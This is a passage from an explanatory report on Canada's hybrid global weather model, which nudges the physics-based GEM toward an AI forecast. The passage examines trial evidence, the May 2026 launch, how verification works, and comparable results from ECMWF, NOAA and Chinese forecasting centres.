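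Other researchers replied that even a perfect forecast of the average would show this pattern. Suppose that the best possible forecast for certain summer days is 38 °C, and that actual temperatures follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 2 °C. If the record is 40 °C, the days that break it will average about 41 °C, so the forecast will look about 3 °C too low on those days. On days above 42 °C, it will look almost 5 °C too low. The error therefore grows with the margin by which the record is broken. Judging forecasts only on days when a record fell also hides false alarms, so it rewards models that predict records too often.

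Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by also selecting cases in which the forecast itself exceeded the record. ECMWF's model still performed better. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study that Zhang co-wrote, found a less one-sided result. It counted misses and false alarms over land in 2022, for forecasts from one to ten days ahead. The table includes Aurora, Microsoft's AI model.

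| Record type | Model | Records missed | Predicted records that didn't happen | Records predicted for each one that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | ECMWF physics-based | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| Heat | GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Heat | Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Wind | ECMWF physics-based | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| Wind | GraphCast | 91% | 68% | 0.27 |
| Wind | Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |

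For heat, the physics-based model has fewer misses than Aurora but more false alarms. A city that opens cooling centres may prefer the physics-based model, because opening them unnecessarily does less harm than missing a deadly day. Someone who loses a lot from each false alarm may prefer Aurora. For wind, GraphCast missed more records than ECMWF's model, and a larger share of the records it predicted were false alarms. This favours the hybrid's design, in which GEM computes the winds near the ground.

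AI models that produce many forecasts from one starting point predict heat much better than physics-based models do. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two Google DeepMind models with ECMWF's set of 50 physics-based forecasts. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records in 2022 were hotter than all 50 physics-based forecasts, while only 9% to 21% were hotter than every forecast in the AI sets. For London on 19 July 2022, even the physics-based forecasts made 12 hours ahead were all too cool.

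The AI models' advantage was smaller against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, where the physics-based forecasts entirely missed 62 to 63% of records and the AI forecasts 50 to 52%. On the original test, a simple statistical correction also cut the physics-based set's misses to 9 to 16%, about the same as the AI models', but the AI models still had better overall scores for extremes.

The results are less consistent for wind. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four AI systems of this type in *Beyond the record*. All four beat ECMWF's physics-based set on heat and cold records, but one was clearly worse on wind, and two others lost their advantage for the most extreme winds at longer lead times. For one of the AI systems, about 99% of the improvement in two-day heat forecasts came from giving less probability to records that didn't happen, which is useful but isn't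 the same as better predicting the records that did.

Which events count as records depends on the analysis researchers use. Wessel and colleagues found about 623,000 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 796,000 in ECMWF's operational analyses, but only 317,000 were in both. The ranking of two models can therefore change with the analysis used to score them, and station measurements are a better reference where they exist.

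This research weakens the general claim that AI models can't predict unprecedented weather. There is still a good case for GEM's role in the hybrid, because GEML is the older type of AI model, which makes a single blurred forecast. The hybrid avoids GEML's most obvious weakness on extremes because it doesn't use GEML's temperatures or winds near the ground.

The hybrid could still inherit a weakness from GEML higher in the atmosphere. During an extreme heat wave, the air several kilometres above the ground can also be unusually warm across thousands of kilometres. If GEML predicted too little warmth there, the nudging would cool GEM's forecast between about 1.5 and 10 km. The 2021 heat wave in the Pacific Northwest and western Canada would be an obvious case to examine, since AI models forecast it less accurately than ECMWF's physics-based model did, according to a presentation by Zhang and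 colleagues. However, the operational GEML was trained on Canadian analyses from that year. To test the hybrid on a heat wave absent from GEML's training data, ECCC would need to use a version trained without 2021 or wait for another extreme heat wave.

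## The parallel trial and operational use since May 2026

Before the switch, ECCC ran the hybrid alongside the old GDPS for more than a year. A trial of that length should give much better evidence than the 122 retrospective forecasts from 2022, but the department's launch documents contain almost none of its results.

### What ECCC compared

Scientists and meteorologists assessed how well each system predicted Canada's weather during the trial, according to CBC's *Environment Canada to use AI in new weather forecasting model*. Environment and Climate Change Canada says in its launch backgrounder that meteorologists monitored the hybrid's forecasts of temperature, precipitation and storms at both large and small scales. Their assessments would be useful because the 2022 test showed only small gains in temperature near the ground and almost none in summer rain. The department reports "continued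 positive results in all stages of testing", but it doesn't explain how the meteorologists recorded their judgments or what result would have delayed the launch.

The GDPS runs twice a day, so a year of parallel running produces about 730 pairs of ten-day forecasts, six times as many as in the 2022 test. These forecasts also cover spring and autumn, which the 2022 test left out. From June 2025, anyone outside the department could download both systems' forecasts and compare them.

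The half-day gain that ECCC has quoted to its data users already appeared in the Meteorological Service of Canada's June 2025 notice, so it probably comes from tests done before the public trial began. The trial may have confirmed the figure, or nobody may have recalculated it.

In September 2025, when the hybrid was already running in parallel, Corbeil and colleagues showed a slide with the words "2nd best performing for 2025 objective scores over North America". The slide doesn't name the competitors, and it's unclear whether the ranking refers to the hybrid or the old GDPS.

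Canada has published scores from a parallel run before. *Objective verification of the GEM 4DVAR parallel runs* covers the trial of a new data assimilation method from 7 December 2004 to 10 March 2005. It compares forecasts of wind, temperature and the height of pressure surfaces with weather balloon measurements, at three levels and over fixed regions. A similar table for the hybrid would provide much of the evidence needed to judge the government's main claim.

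### A late change to the AI component

The system ECCC launched differed slightly from the one it had tested for a year. The Meteorological Service of Canada announced the retrained GEML only in late April 2026, so the older version, trained only on European data, probably guided GEM for most of the trial.

The update did not change the basic method, so the trial is still good evidence that nudging works reliably from day to day. It is weaker evidence of how much the operational system gains, because that depends on how well the current GEML predicts large patterns.

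Tests on weather from 2025, which the retrained GEML had not seen in training, partly fill this gap. Separovic and colleagues focused on an experimental version for short-range forecasts. From day two to day five, its errors against weather balloons in the northern mid-latitudes and beyond were 5 to 15% smaller than the old GDPS's. They also compared it with a version that used the operational GEML and the standard nudging settings. From January to March, the standard version was more accurate than the experimental one beyond day three. On days four and five of those forecasts, the standard version should therefore have beaten the old GDPS by at least about 5%, in line with the 2022 results.

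### What only a live trial can test

The parallel trial tested the model on weather that hadn't happened yet, so nobody could have trained the network on that weather or adjusted the nudging to suit it. Retrospective tests are more vulnerable to this kind of fitting, because scientists who try many settings on the same past season tend to pick the ones that happen to work well in that season.

A live forecast also has to be ready on time, twice a day, even when a computer breaks down. In a retrospective test, scientists can restart a failed run the next morning. The hybrid adds a possible point of failure because GEM needs GEML's output. If that output were missing, ECCC could in principle set the nudging fraction ω to zero and run GEM on its own, which would be very close to the old GDPS.

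The observations keep changing too. According to the Meteorological Service of Canada's chronology, ECCC added data from the satellites NOAA-21 and GOES-19 in May and June 2025. It also began automatically updating its lists of trusted balloon, aircraft and ground-based satellite-navigation data every six hours. Staff had previously compiled the lists by hand each month. Each change slightly alters the analysis GEML starts from. A neural network can perform poorly on inputs that differ from its training data, so it was useful to run GEML through several such changes before relying on it.

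Meteorologists may notice problems that don't show up in an average score. If a model predicts a false band of snow in the lee of the Rockies once a month, the national score will barely change, but a forecaster in Calgary will soon stop trusting the model. Forecasters also need time to learn how a new model tends to behave before a dangerous storm arrives.

Still, a single year contains few extreme events, and scientists can't repeat it with different settings. ECCC needed the retrospective tests to design the hybrid and the live trial to find out whether the hybrid was reliable.

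### How ECCC made the switch

The launch date moved several times. Corbeil and colleagues had expected the launch in winter 2026. In December 2025, the Meteorological Service of Canada expected it in April, according to its *Operationalization of the spectrally nudged GDPS (AI) and important associated changes* (2025). A later notice from the service set the date at 20 May.

The last delay, to 26 May, moved the hybrid's launch to the day ECCC was due to withdraw some old data files from its regional model. The Meteorological Service of Canada explained in its notice that making both changes on the same day would be simpler to manage and would reduce the risk of problems. It mentioned no fault in the hybrid.

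Some published start dates are wrong. The French half of the Meteorological Service of Canada's confirmation gives 25 May, while the English half and earlier reminders give 26 May. On 7 June, VOCM's *AI Weather Forecasting Coming This Summer* (2026) reported to listeners in Newfoundland that the full model would arrive later in the summer, although it had already been running for 12 days.

Most Canadians would not have noticed the switch on the day, but people who feed the raw data into their own software had to update it because ECCC changed the file names, folders and grid layout. The grid now starts at longitude 0° instead of −180°, so a program that located Halifax by counting columns from the edge would have returned data for Inner Mongolia if it had not been updated.

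Before the switch to the hybrid model, ECCC opened the new folders for several derived products and filled them with output from the old model so that users could test their software. The same folders carried products made from the hybrid starting with the 12 UTC run on 26 May, according to the Meteorological Service of Canada.

These derived products matter more to the public than the raw maps. They include statistically corrected forecasts from PROGNOS, gridded forecasts of everyday weather elements, a global sea-ice analysis, and the SCRIBE matrices, tables of forecast weather for individual places that ECCC uses to prepare its public forecasts.

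PROGNOS bases its corrections on how a model's past forecasts near each weather station compared with the station's measurements, according to Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Global Deterministic Prediction System (GDPS) statistically post-processed by PROGNOS-MLR* (2025). A correction fitted to one model may not suit its replacement. Suppose the old GDPS was 2 °C too warm on winter mornings at Brandon, and PROGNOS subtracted 2 °C to compensate. If the hybrid is only 1 °C too warm there, the same correction makes the forecast 1 °C too cold. The problem should be mild because GEM still computes the weather near the ground, and the year of parallel forecasts gave ECCC data for refitting the corrections. Still, an improvement in the raw model may not fully carry over to the forecasts people see on their phones.

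### Where the hybrid enters the public forecast

The hybrid mainly affects the later part of the seven-day forecast. For the first two days, forecasters have the High Resolution Deterministic Prediction System (HRDPS), a much more detailed model that covers Canada on a 2.5 km grid.

A regional model like this one needs another model to supply the weather entering at its edges. A storm moving at 15 metres per second travels about 2,600 km in two days, slightly more than the distance from Vancouver to Thunder Bay, so much of the country's weather on day two may have been outside the region or near its edge when the forecast began.

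The HRDPS gets this information from a 10 km version of the global model that is separate from the hybrid, according to the Meteorological Service of Canada's *HRDPS Changelog*. In April 2026, Separovic and colleagues wrote that they still wanted to test nudging in that version. The AI component therefore has little or no influence on the most detailed forecasts for today and tomorrow.

| Forecast | ECCC system | Steered by AI at launch? |
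|---|---|---|
| First two days, most of Canada | HRDPS, 2.5 km grid | No |
| Short range, Arctic | Canadian Arctic Prediction System, 3 km grid | No |
| Later days of the seven-day forecast | GDPS, 15 km grid | Yes |
| Range of possible outcomes | Global Ensemble Prediction System, 25 km grid | No |
| Months ahead | Seasonal prediction system | No |

The hybrid isn't the main source of the public forecast for much of the first three days, which is a second reason to doubt the April promise of better short-term forecasts.

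The 10 km version also supplies weather data to many of ECCC's environmental models, which cover areas such as water, ice and waves. An unusually good or bad forecast from one of those models in the summer of 2026 may be very weak evidence about the hybrid.

Stéphane Gaudreault, an ECCC official, seemed to describe the opposite arrangement in June when he told reporters that the hybrid "is really intended for the short term", according to VOCM. He was contrasting it with "very long-term forecasts", for which ECCC does not yet use the AI model, so he most likely meant days rather than months. The station also reported that meteorologists will use their normal predictions along with an AI prediction, which is misleading because the hybrid produces a single forecast.

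### Measuring its accuracy since the launch

The Canadian Meteorological Centre, which runs ECCC's models, scores them daily by World Meteorological Organization (WMO) standards and exchanges some of the scores with other major centres every month. Its *Numerical Weather Prediction (NWP) Model Verification* charts the root-mean-square error (RMSE) of the 500 hPa height against weather balloon measurements over North America.

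The Canadian Meteorological Centre's *Monthly time series* charts track day-one and day-five forecast errors for the GDPS and for global models from Britain, ECMWF, Japan, Germany, the United States and France. Using them to judge the hybrid requires allowing for the seasons, because pressure patterns weaken in summer and every model's error in metres shrinks between April and July. A new model launched in May will therefore look successful regardless of its quality.

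Comparing the GDPS with another centre's model over the same months removes most of this effect. As an invented example, suppose the Canadian error falls from 50 metres in April to 40 in July, a drop of 20%, while ECMWF's falls from 40 to 34. The Canadian error was 1.25 times ECMWF's before the switch and about 1.18 times afterwards, so the real improvement is closer to 6%. This assumes ECMWF didn't change its own model in the meantime, so comparing with several centres is safer.

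The best comparison would be with the old GDPS on the same days, but that became harder after the launch, when ECCC stopped producing the old public data. The difference this makes is easy to underestimate. If forecast errors follow a bell curve and each forecast is independent of the others, the number of forecasts needed from each system to detect a fractional improvement g with reasonable confidence is roughly

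n = 4(1 − r²) / g².

Here r is the correlation between the two systems' errors. Suppose the hybrid's error is 5% smaller, so g is 0.05. If the old system's forecasts come from one year and the hybrid's from another, the errors are unrelated and r is 0. The formula then gives 1,600 forecasts from each system, or more than four years of daily forecasts for one town. If the two systems forecast the same days, they tend to make similar mistakes. If r is 0.9, about 300 forecasts are enough.

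An ordinary person can't reliably tell whether the forecast has improved or worsened since May. Husain expects Canadians to see no difference in how forecasts look, and a 5% smaller error would also be hard to notice. Checking forecasts against hundreds of weather stations helps, but less than the number of stations suggests, because one misplaced storm spoils the forecast for all the stations near it.

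The parallel trial avoided this difficulty, which makes its unpublished scores valuable. The most useful would be each system's errors in temperature, wind and precipitation at Canadian stations, broken down by forecast day and season. Counts of false alarms and missed storms would also help. The centre's charts of 500 hPa height can show whether forecasts of large-scale weather patterns improved, but not whether a six-day forecast of snow in Moncton is now as good as a five-day forecast used to be.

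### The 2026 hurricane season

The 2026 Atlantic hurricane season was a limited test of the hybrid's clearest advantage in severe weather, more accurate forecasts of cyclone tracks. No hurricane had formed when the season's usual peak passed on 10 September, according to Global News' *Record slow hurricane season, but Maritimers warned to stay vigilant*. The season produced ten named storms, compared with an average of 14 (Brookings, 2026, *Atlantic hurricane season ends with below-average activity in 2026*).

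Because the Atlantic was quiet, there were fewer chances to see how the hybrid handles the storms that threaten Atlantic Canada, which often change structure as they move north over colder water. ECCC could still evaluate the hybrid properly by including Pacific storms, as it did for 2022.

A different AI model, Google DeepMind's hurricane model, got a lot of attention that season. By early September, it had predicted tracks more accurately than all other publicly available guidance in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. It also beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, according to *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026). In October, it did well again with Hurricane Isaias, which approached the Gulf Coast of Alabama and Florida.

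The season supports the general idea behind the Canadian hybrid, that AI can predict the winds that steer a hurricane very well in real time, but the hybrid shouldn't be credited with these results. GEML descends from an older DeepMind model and makes a single forecast, while DeepMind's newest experimental system makes 64 at a time. AI models also differ a great deal from one another, as Lowry (2026) pointed out after Isaias in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*. Measuring how much of that skill reaches GEM through the nudging would require scoring the hybrid's own tracks.

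### What an outside forecaster expects

Chris Scott, whose company competes with ECCC for Canadian weather audiences, gave a measured view of AI forecasting three months after the launch. He wrote about the technology in general rather than the Canadian hybrid. He has reason to be enthusiastic, because his company has trained its own global AI model using DeepMind's technology.

Scott wrote that AI models run 10 to 100 times faster than traditional ones, but that the improvement in accuracy is much smaller. People want to know whether it will rain between 2 and 5 p.m. three days from now, and he expects AI to refine the answer but not to give a definite yes or no.

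Scott doesn't expect AI to take his job, though he thinks it is already changing it.

### What meteorologists will do

ECCC likewise called its own meteorologists' judgment "critical" in April, but it also has a broader plan to change how they spend their time. The 2025 slides by Corbeil and colleagues divide the work into routine public forecasts, warnings, and advice to public authorities. Under the plan, automated systems would produce high-resolution forecasts of routine elements, such as temperature and wind. Meteorologists would concentrate on dangerous weather, explaining it to the public, and helping emergency managers make decisions.

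The slides describe this as a move from "what the weather will be" to "what the weather will do". For example, a meteorologist forecasting 40 mm of rain would add that the ground is already saturated, that underpasses may flood during the evening rush hour, and that the city should have crews ready by three o'clock. Parts of the plan have already reached the public, including the storm-shaped warning areas and the Thunderstorm Outlooks.

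The plan and the April statement are compatible if "critical" refers mainly to high-impact weather. The hybrid also fits the plan well because it improves the forecast most at four to seven days, when the public forecast is only a general outlook and forecasters can add the least. It does little for the first two days, when forecasters' knowledge of local hills, lakes and sea breezes is most useful.

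Automating routine forecasts may make forecasters slower to recognise when the model is going wrong in an emergency, because they learn how it behaves by working with it on hundreds of ordinary days. It also gives them more time to study a coming storm, since they no longer have to adjust tomorrow's high for 50 towns. Which effect is larger will depend on staffing, training, and whether forecasters keep checking the automated forecasts against the observed weather.

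ECCC's scientists expect frequent changes to the AI component, which could make this harder. The April 2026 update came only weeks before the launch, after forecasters had spent most of a year watching the earlier version. If ECCC replaces the AI component every year or so, meteorologists will have less time to learn each version's weaknesses, and there won't be enough time between versions for a trial of more than a year.

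## Results from other forecasting centres

ECCC has published few scores from its own trial, but scientists in Europe and China have tested spectral nudging with other pairs of physics-based and AI models. Their tests address whether the method improves forecasts from models other than GEM. Canadian data alone can't settle this, because GraphCast might happen to correct an unusual fault in GEM.

Nudging also improved ECMWF's model, which stayed as accurate for up to 12 to 18 hours longer outside the tropics. This gain is somewhat larger than in ECCC's 2022 results for the Northern Hemisphere, but less than the full day the Canadian government promised.

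### ECMWF's single forecasts

ECMWF has a physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), with a 9 km grid and 137 vertical levels, and an AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). In the summer of 2025, *Hybrid forecasting* (Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues) described a first attempt to nudge IFS toward AIFS. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports the full test, which ran ten-day forecasts with and without nudging from every day between June 2024 and February 2026.

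The test includes about 640 pairs from all four seasons, five times as many as in ECCC's 2022 test. The AI model's training data ended in 2023, so it included none of the weather being predicted.

ECMWF's scientists kept much of the Canadian design, including the 12-hour relaxation time, which also worked best in their own tests. Their main change was to the vertical levels. ECCC has to interpolate from GEML's 13 levels to GEM's 84, and it doesn't nudge near the ground. ECMWF trained a special version of AIFS that predicts all 137 IFS levels, so it can steer IFS from the ground up to the tropopause, the boundary between the stratosphere and the lower atmosphere, where most weather happens. To save computing, this version uses a coarse grid with points about 120 km apart, which is enough for patterns wider than 2,000 km.

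ECMWF also tested the Canadian setup, using the 13 levels of the ordinary AIFS. This hybrid still beat IFS but was less accurate than the 137-level version, particularly in the first three days. It also made forecasts worse in parts of the tropics where low sheets of cloud are common. The small number of levels, as well as the scales ECCC nudges, may therefore help explain why ECCC's gains were negligible in the first three days. With 13 levels, interpolation added 25 to 30% to the computation needed to run the model, close to the 25% that ECCC measured, while the 137-level version added 13%.

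Immediately after the start of a forecast, IFS does better without nudging. ECMWF therefore phases the nudging in with

f(t) = ½ [tanh(t / 2.4 hours − 1) + 1],

which multiplies its strength. The nudging begins at about 12% of full strength, reaches half after 2.4 hours and is practically complete after 12.

ECMWF nudges the rotation of the wind but not its divergence, which measures how fast air spreads out from a point. When ECMWF also nudged divergence, forecasts of tropical surface pressure got worse, because AIFS output is too infrequent to trace an atmospheric tide that rises and falls twice a day. AIFS produces output every six hours, which gives only two points in each 12-hour cycle. ECCC nudges the full wind, including divergence, at the same six-hour spacing, so its hybrid could have a similar fault in the tropics.

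### How much ECMWF gained

ECMWF's largest gain, up to a day and a half, was in the tropics, where ECCC also found its largest gains. Outside the tropics, the gain was 12 to 18 hours, the same range that Husain and colleagues gave for the Canadian hybrid in 2025. IFS is one of the most accurate physics-based models, so a weaker model might gain more from a good AI reference. Canada's gain could therefore be larger than ECMWF's, but the European results give no particular reason to expect a gain of 24 hours at Canadian latitudes.

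ECMWF's hybrid gained about 6 to 12 hours of lead time in forecasts of temperature and wind near the ground in the Northern Hemisphere. Errors in these variables, measured against weather stations, typically shrank by 3 to 5%. ECCC hasn't published the gain in lead time for its own hybrid, so ECMWF's is a useful guide to what people might notice. It may be too optimistic for Canada, because ECMWF nudges the air near the ground and ECCC doesn't.

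ECCC found that nudging improved Northern Hemisphere forecasts more in winter than in summer, whereas Polichtchouk and colleagues found the largest gains outside the tropics in the summer hemisphere. ECCC's Southern Hemisphere results fit the European pattern, which makes its Northern Hemisphere finding less certain.

Average scores can hide occasional very bad forecasts, which meteorologists call busts. ECMWF counted a six-day forecast as a bust when its anomaly correlation for the 500 hPa height fell below 40% over a region.

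| Region | Busts without nudging | Busts with nudging |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 6 | 3 |
| North America | 14 | 9 |
| East Asia | 12 | 5 |

This matters to forecasters, who can lose more trust over one very bad forecast than they gain from a month of slightly better ones. The counts are small, though, and forecasts that start on consecutive days can fail because of the same weather system. The North American region includes Calgary, Winnipeg and Toronto but not Vancouver or Halifax.

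Forecasts of tropical cyclone tracks improved by up to about 50 km, or roughly 12 hours, while predicted storm strength hardly changed. ECCC also found that tracks improved with little change in strength.

ECMWF assessed forecasts of extremes on land with a score that counts errors only beyond a threshold. Errors for temperatures above 35 °C or below −10 °C shrank by up to 9% over flat terrain. Strong-wind forecasts improved slightly at longer lead times. Forecasts of heavy summer rain improved by up to 5% in hilly and mountainous areas, while those of heavy winter precipitation got slightly worse, though the change wasn't statistically significant. ECCC's clearest precipitation gain was in winter, but ECCC measured all amounts over North America, whereas ECMWF counted only days with 30 mm or more across the hemisphere.

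The temperature result partly supports the Canadian government's statement that a hybrid predicts extremes more accurately. ECCC compared its hybrid with the old GDPS without considering the timing of hot days, and found no difference. ECMWF compared each forecast with the measurement for the same place and time, and found an improvement over its physics-based model.

### Keeping the two models in step

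An AI model may need retraining as the weather service around it changes. ECMWF compared two versions of its special AIFS. The last stage of training used analyses from 2016 to 2020 for one version and from 2016 to 2023 for the other. The three additional years improved the hybrid's scores by up to 10%, with the largest gains in the tropics and the Southern Hemisphere. The scientists couldn't separate the benefit of more data from the benefit of newer data.

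In May 2026, ECMWF upgraded its system for producing analyses. In slides for its users, ECMWF (2026) reported that the new analyses were more accurate but that AIFS forecasts became significantly worse when started from them. Retraining AIFS on the new analyses solved the problem. ECCC faces the same risk whenever it makes a large change to its own analyses.

Nudging could also hide mistakes in the physics-based model. If a change to GEM's cloud formulas made its large patterns worse, nudging would pull them back toward the AI forecast, and the scores might still look fine. ECMWF tested this by doubling the rate at which rising storm clouds mix with the air around them, a change already known to harm large-scale forecasts. The harm was still visible with nudging, but it was about half as large in upper-level temperature and wind. Polichtchouk and colleagues therefore recommend that scientists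 also keep testing changes to the physics without nudging.

### ECMWF's ensembles

An ensemble is a set of slightly different forecasts that shows how uncertain the outlook is. Nudging every forecast in the set toward the same AI forecast would make them more alike, and the outlook would seem more certain than it is.

Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* by pairing each of 50 IFS forecasts with its own AI forecast. Both forecasts in a pair start from the same slightly altered analysis, and the system nudges the IFS forecast only toward the AI forecast in its pair. The AI forecasts come from a version of AIFS-ENS, so they differ from one another by realistic amounts.

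The team ran 15-day forecasts from about 200 starting dates between October 2025 and May 2026. Nudging added up to two days of useful lead time in the tropics and about half a day elsewhere. Forecast errors shrank by more than the spread did, so the improvement didn't come from making the forecasts overconfident. For tropical cyclone tracks, the gain was roughly 12 to 24 hours of lead time between day three and day six.

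The hybrid's scores improved by only 1 to 3% when checked against weather stations, compared with up to 15% near the ground when checked against ECMWF's own analysis. AIFS-ENS was trained on ECMWF's analyses, so the second comparison may favour the hybrid, and the station figures are probably closer to what the public would experience. A few forecasts got worse. For example, forecasts of humidity near the ground in the tropics were about 2% worse over the first six days.

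AIFS-ENS doesn't blur small patterns, so ECMWF could also try nudging more of them. In tests on a coarser grid, lowering the cut-off from about 2,000 km to about 1,000 km improved upper-air scores by only another 1 to 2%, and lowering it to about 500 km brought no further improvement. Nudging smaller patterns may therefore not help the hybrid much, though the AI model in these tests had a 120 km grid and a finer one might do better.

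### Two Chinese tests

Niu, a scientist at the Shanghai Typhoon Institute, tried the method on a regional model in *ML-Physical Fusion Models Are Accelerating the Paradigm Shift in Operational Typhoon Forecasting* (2025). Niu first compared existing forecasts for 22 typhoons in 2024. FuXi, a Chinese AI model trained on 39 years of ERA5 data, predicted the tracks best, with an average error of about 100 km after three days, but was the worst at predicting the storms' strength. The reverse was true of the physics-based Shanghai Typhoon Model.

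Niu then nudged the Shanghai model toward FuXi and ran one five-day forecast for each of two super typhoons.

The Shanghai model alone put the track of Typhoon Yagi, in early September 2024, too far north. The hybrid's track was further south, close to the true one and almost identical to FuXi's. The hybrid and the Shanghai model alone predicted similar wind speeds for the first three days. After that, the Shanghai model brought the typhoon ashore too early and weakened it, while the hybrid correctly kept it over the sea, so the better track also improved the later intensity forecast. The hybrid also scored higher for heavy rain, especially on the fifth day.

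The hybrid's forecast for Krathon, later that month, matched the observed track for the first 66 hours. The hybrid and the Shanghai model both forecast winds that were too weak, but closer to the observed strength than FuXi's.

Two forecasts are far too few to measure an average gain, but they support the physical argument, since FuXi's large-scale winds corrected the storm's path while the Shanghai model kept the storm strong.

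The China Meteorological Administration has also nudged its global model toward FuXi. *An Online Spectral Nudging-Based Correction System* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hybrid predicted large-scale patterns about as well as FuXi and kept the global model's advantages in rainfall intensity and cyclone strength. The Chinese team began work on the system in early 2024, before ECCC released its study, and arrived at the same design independently. The tests started FuXi from ERA5, which isn't available in time for a live forecast, so the system would need another starting point in daily use and would probably lose some accuracy.

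### What the repeated tests add

The improvement now appears with four physics-based models and three families of AI model.

| | ECCC research version | ECMWF, single forecasts | ECMWF, ensemble | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based model | GEM, 15 km | IFS, 9 km | IFS, 9 km | Regional, 9 km |
| AI model | GraphCast | AIFS | AIFS-ENS | FuXi |
| Smallest patterns nudged | About 2,250 km | About 2,000 km | About 2,000 km | About 1,000 km |
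| Heights nudged | 1.5–10 km | Ground to tropopause | Ground to tropopause | Above 1.5 km |
| Relaxation time | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours | 6 hours |
| Extra computing | 25% | 13% | 9% | Not given |

The gain evidently comes from the method and not just from a lucky match between GEM and GraphCast, provided that the AI model predicts large patterns better than the physics-based one. The settings don't have to be exact, since the relaxation time and the cut-off each vary by a factor of about two across these results.

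The tests are less independent than the number of models suggests. GraphCast, AIFS and FuXi were all trained on ERA5, so they may share its weaknesses and handle the same kinds of weather badly. The people who built each hybrid also tested it. The size of Canada's gain still has to be measured using Canadian forecasts.

### Running an AI model on its own

A weather service can also run an AI model alongside its physics-based one and let forecasters consult both, as ECMWF does with AIFS. The first operational version of AIFS dates from February 2025, according to ECMWF's 2026 slides. The paper on single forecasts gives February 2024, which is probably a mistake. ECMWF introduced new versions for both single forecasts and ensembles with the 06 UTC run on 12 May 2026, according to its *Confirmation* (2026).

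In ECMWF's tests, AIFS alone did about as well as the hybrid, the nudged IFS. AIFS was marginally more accurate in the upper air outside the tropics and ahead by roughly a day in the tropics. It also predicted near-surface temperature and precipitation better. The hybrid was better on surface wind up to day five, and it produced cyclones of more realistic strength.

ECCC, by contrast, found that its hybrid outperformed GraphCast in the middle and upper atmosphere. But ECCC had removed small patterns from both forecasts before comparing them, and ECMWF hadn't, so blurring may have improved AIFS's scores. Blurring can't be the whole explanation, because AIFS-ENS doesn't blur in this way and still beat the hybrid ensemble on tropical temperature and, by a wide margin, on temperature near the ground.

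The case for a hybrid therefore depends less on average accuracy than on detail and the range of variables. A hybrid supplies all of the physics-based model's variables on that model's finer grid. At ECMWF, the physics-based model's grid points are 9 km apart, compared with 28 km for AIFS. The difference is smaller in Canada, where the spacing is 15 km for the physics-based model and about 28 km for GEML. AI models are also adding variables, and the May 2026 version of AIFS predicts ocean waves and snow cover.

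The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) launched its own AI systems in December 2025. It made its single-forecast model, AIGFS, by retraining a Google DeepMind model, according to *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025). A 16-day AIGFS forecast takes about 40 minutes and uses 0.3% of the computing that NOAA's physics-based equivalent needs, Carrier Management (2026) reported.

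Britain has been slower to put AI into daily use. Its Met Office is developing an AI model called FastNet with the Alan Turing Institute, and announced in 2026 that FastNet had roughly matched the RMSE of the Met Office's physics-based global model. FastNet was "not yet operational" in July, according to Meteorological Technology International. China's national forecasting centre has begun to evaluate an AI global system in operational use, according to *Preliminary Evaluation the Operational Application Effect of "Fengqing"* (Li, Gong and Cao, 2026), which was presented at a conference in May.

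### Pooling AI and physics-based forecasts

NOAA also combines physics-based and AI models, but without nudging. Its Hybrid-GEFS merges 31 physics-based forecasts and 31 AI forecasts into a 62-member ensemble. In early tests, the combined ensemble consistently outperformed either set alone, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). The AI ensemble alone stayed skilful 18 to 24 hours longer than the physics-based one.

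Pooling works because different models make different mistakes. If two forecasts have errors of the same typical size, and r is the correlation between those errors, then the error of their average is smaller by the factor

√[(1 + r) / 2].

With a correlation of 0.6, the average has an error about 11% smaller than either forecast. With a correlation of 1, averaging gains nothing.

Pooling is simpler than nudging because each model runs exactly as before, and a failure in one doesn't affect the other. But pooling doesn't improve any of the physics-based forecasts. If the two models put a trough in different places, a pooled ensemble shows both possibilities. That may work well for estimating the probability of a storm, but nudging is more useful when someone needs one complete and consistent forecast, for example to drive a model of river flow.

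### Is the Canadian system the first in the world?

ECCC called the hybrid "groundbreaking" in its April news release but didn't claim a world first. It made that claim in the May launch backgrounder, without specifying in what sense the hybrid was first. Caron had already made two different claims in SteinbachOnline's interview *Environment Canada soon to use AI for forecasting*. One was that ECCC would be the first meteorological service with a public forecast partly generated by AI. The other was about the blend of AI and physics: "we will be the first weather service in the world to implement this."

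| Date | Organisation | What it put into use |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | ECMWF | A single-forecast AI model |
| 2025 hurricane season | US National Hurricane Center | AI models as guidance for official forecasts |
| December 2025 | NOAA | AI models, and a pooled AI and physics-based ensemble |
| 26 May 2026 | ECCC | A global physics-based model nudged toward AI |

The National Hurricane Center began using AI weather models as guidance during the 2025 season, its science operations officer, Wallace Hogsett, said in a National Weather Service interview. Its forecasters cited Google DeepMind's model in many of their published discussions, particularly for Hurricane Melissa, Michigan Public (2025) reported. The model also gave them extra confidence to issue unusually aggressive forecasts in the days before Melissa, according to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand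 out* (2025).

The hybrid's output goes directly into the tables that ECCC uses to prepare its public forecasts, so Caron could argue with some justification that AI helps to generate the forecast in Canada, whereas American forecasters only consulted it. But Caron also described AI's role in Canada as "upstream" of the human forecasters, who interpret the data before the public sees a forecast, and the hurricane forecasters worked in a similar way. To defend the claim, ECCC would have to show that no other service had fed AI output into its routine public forecasts before May 2026, and it hasn't done so.

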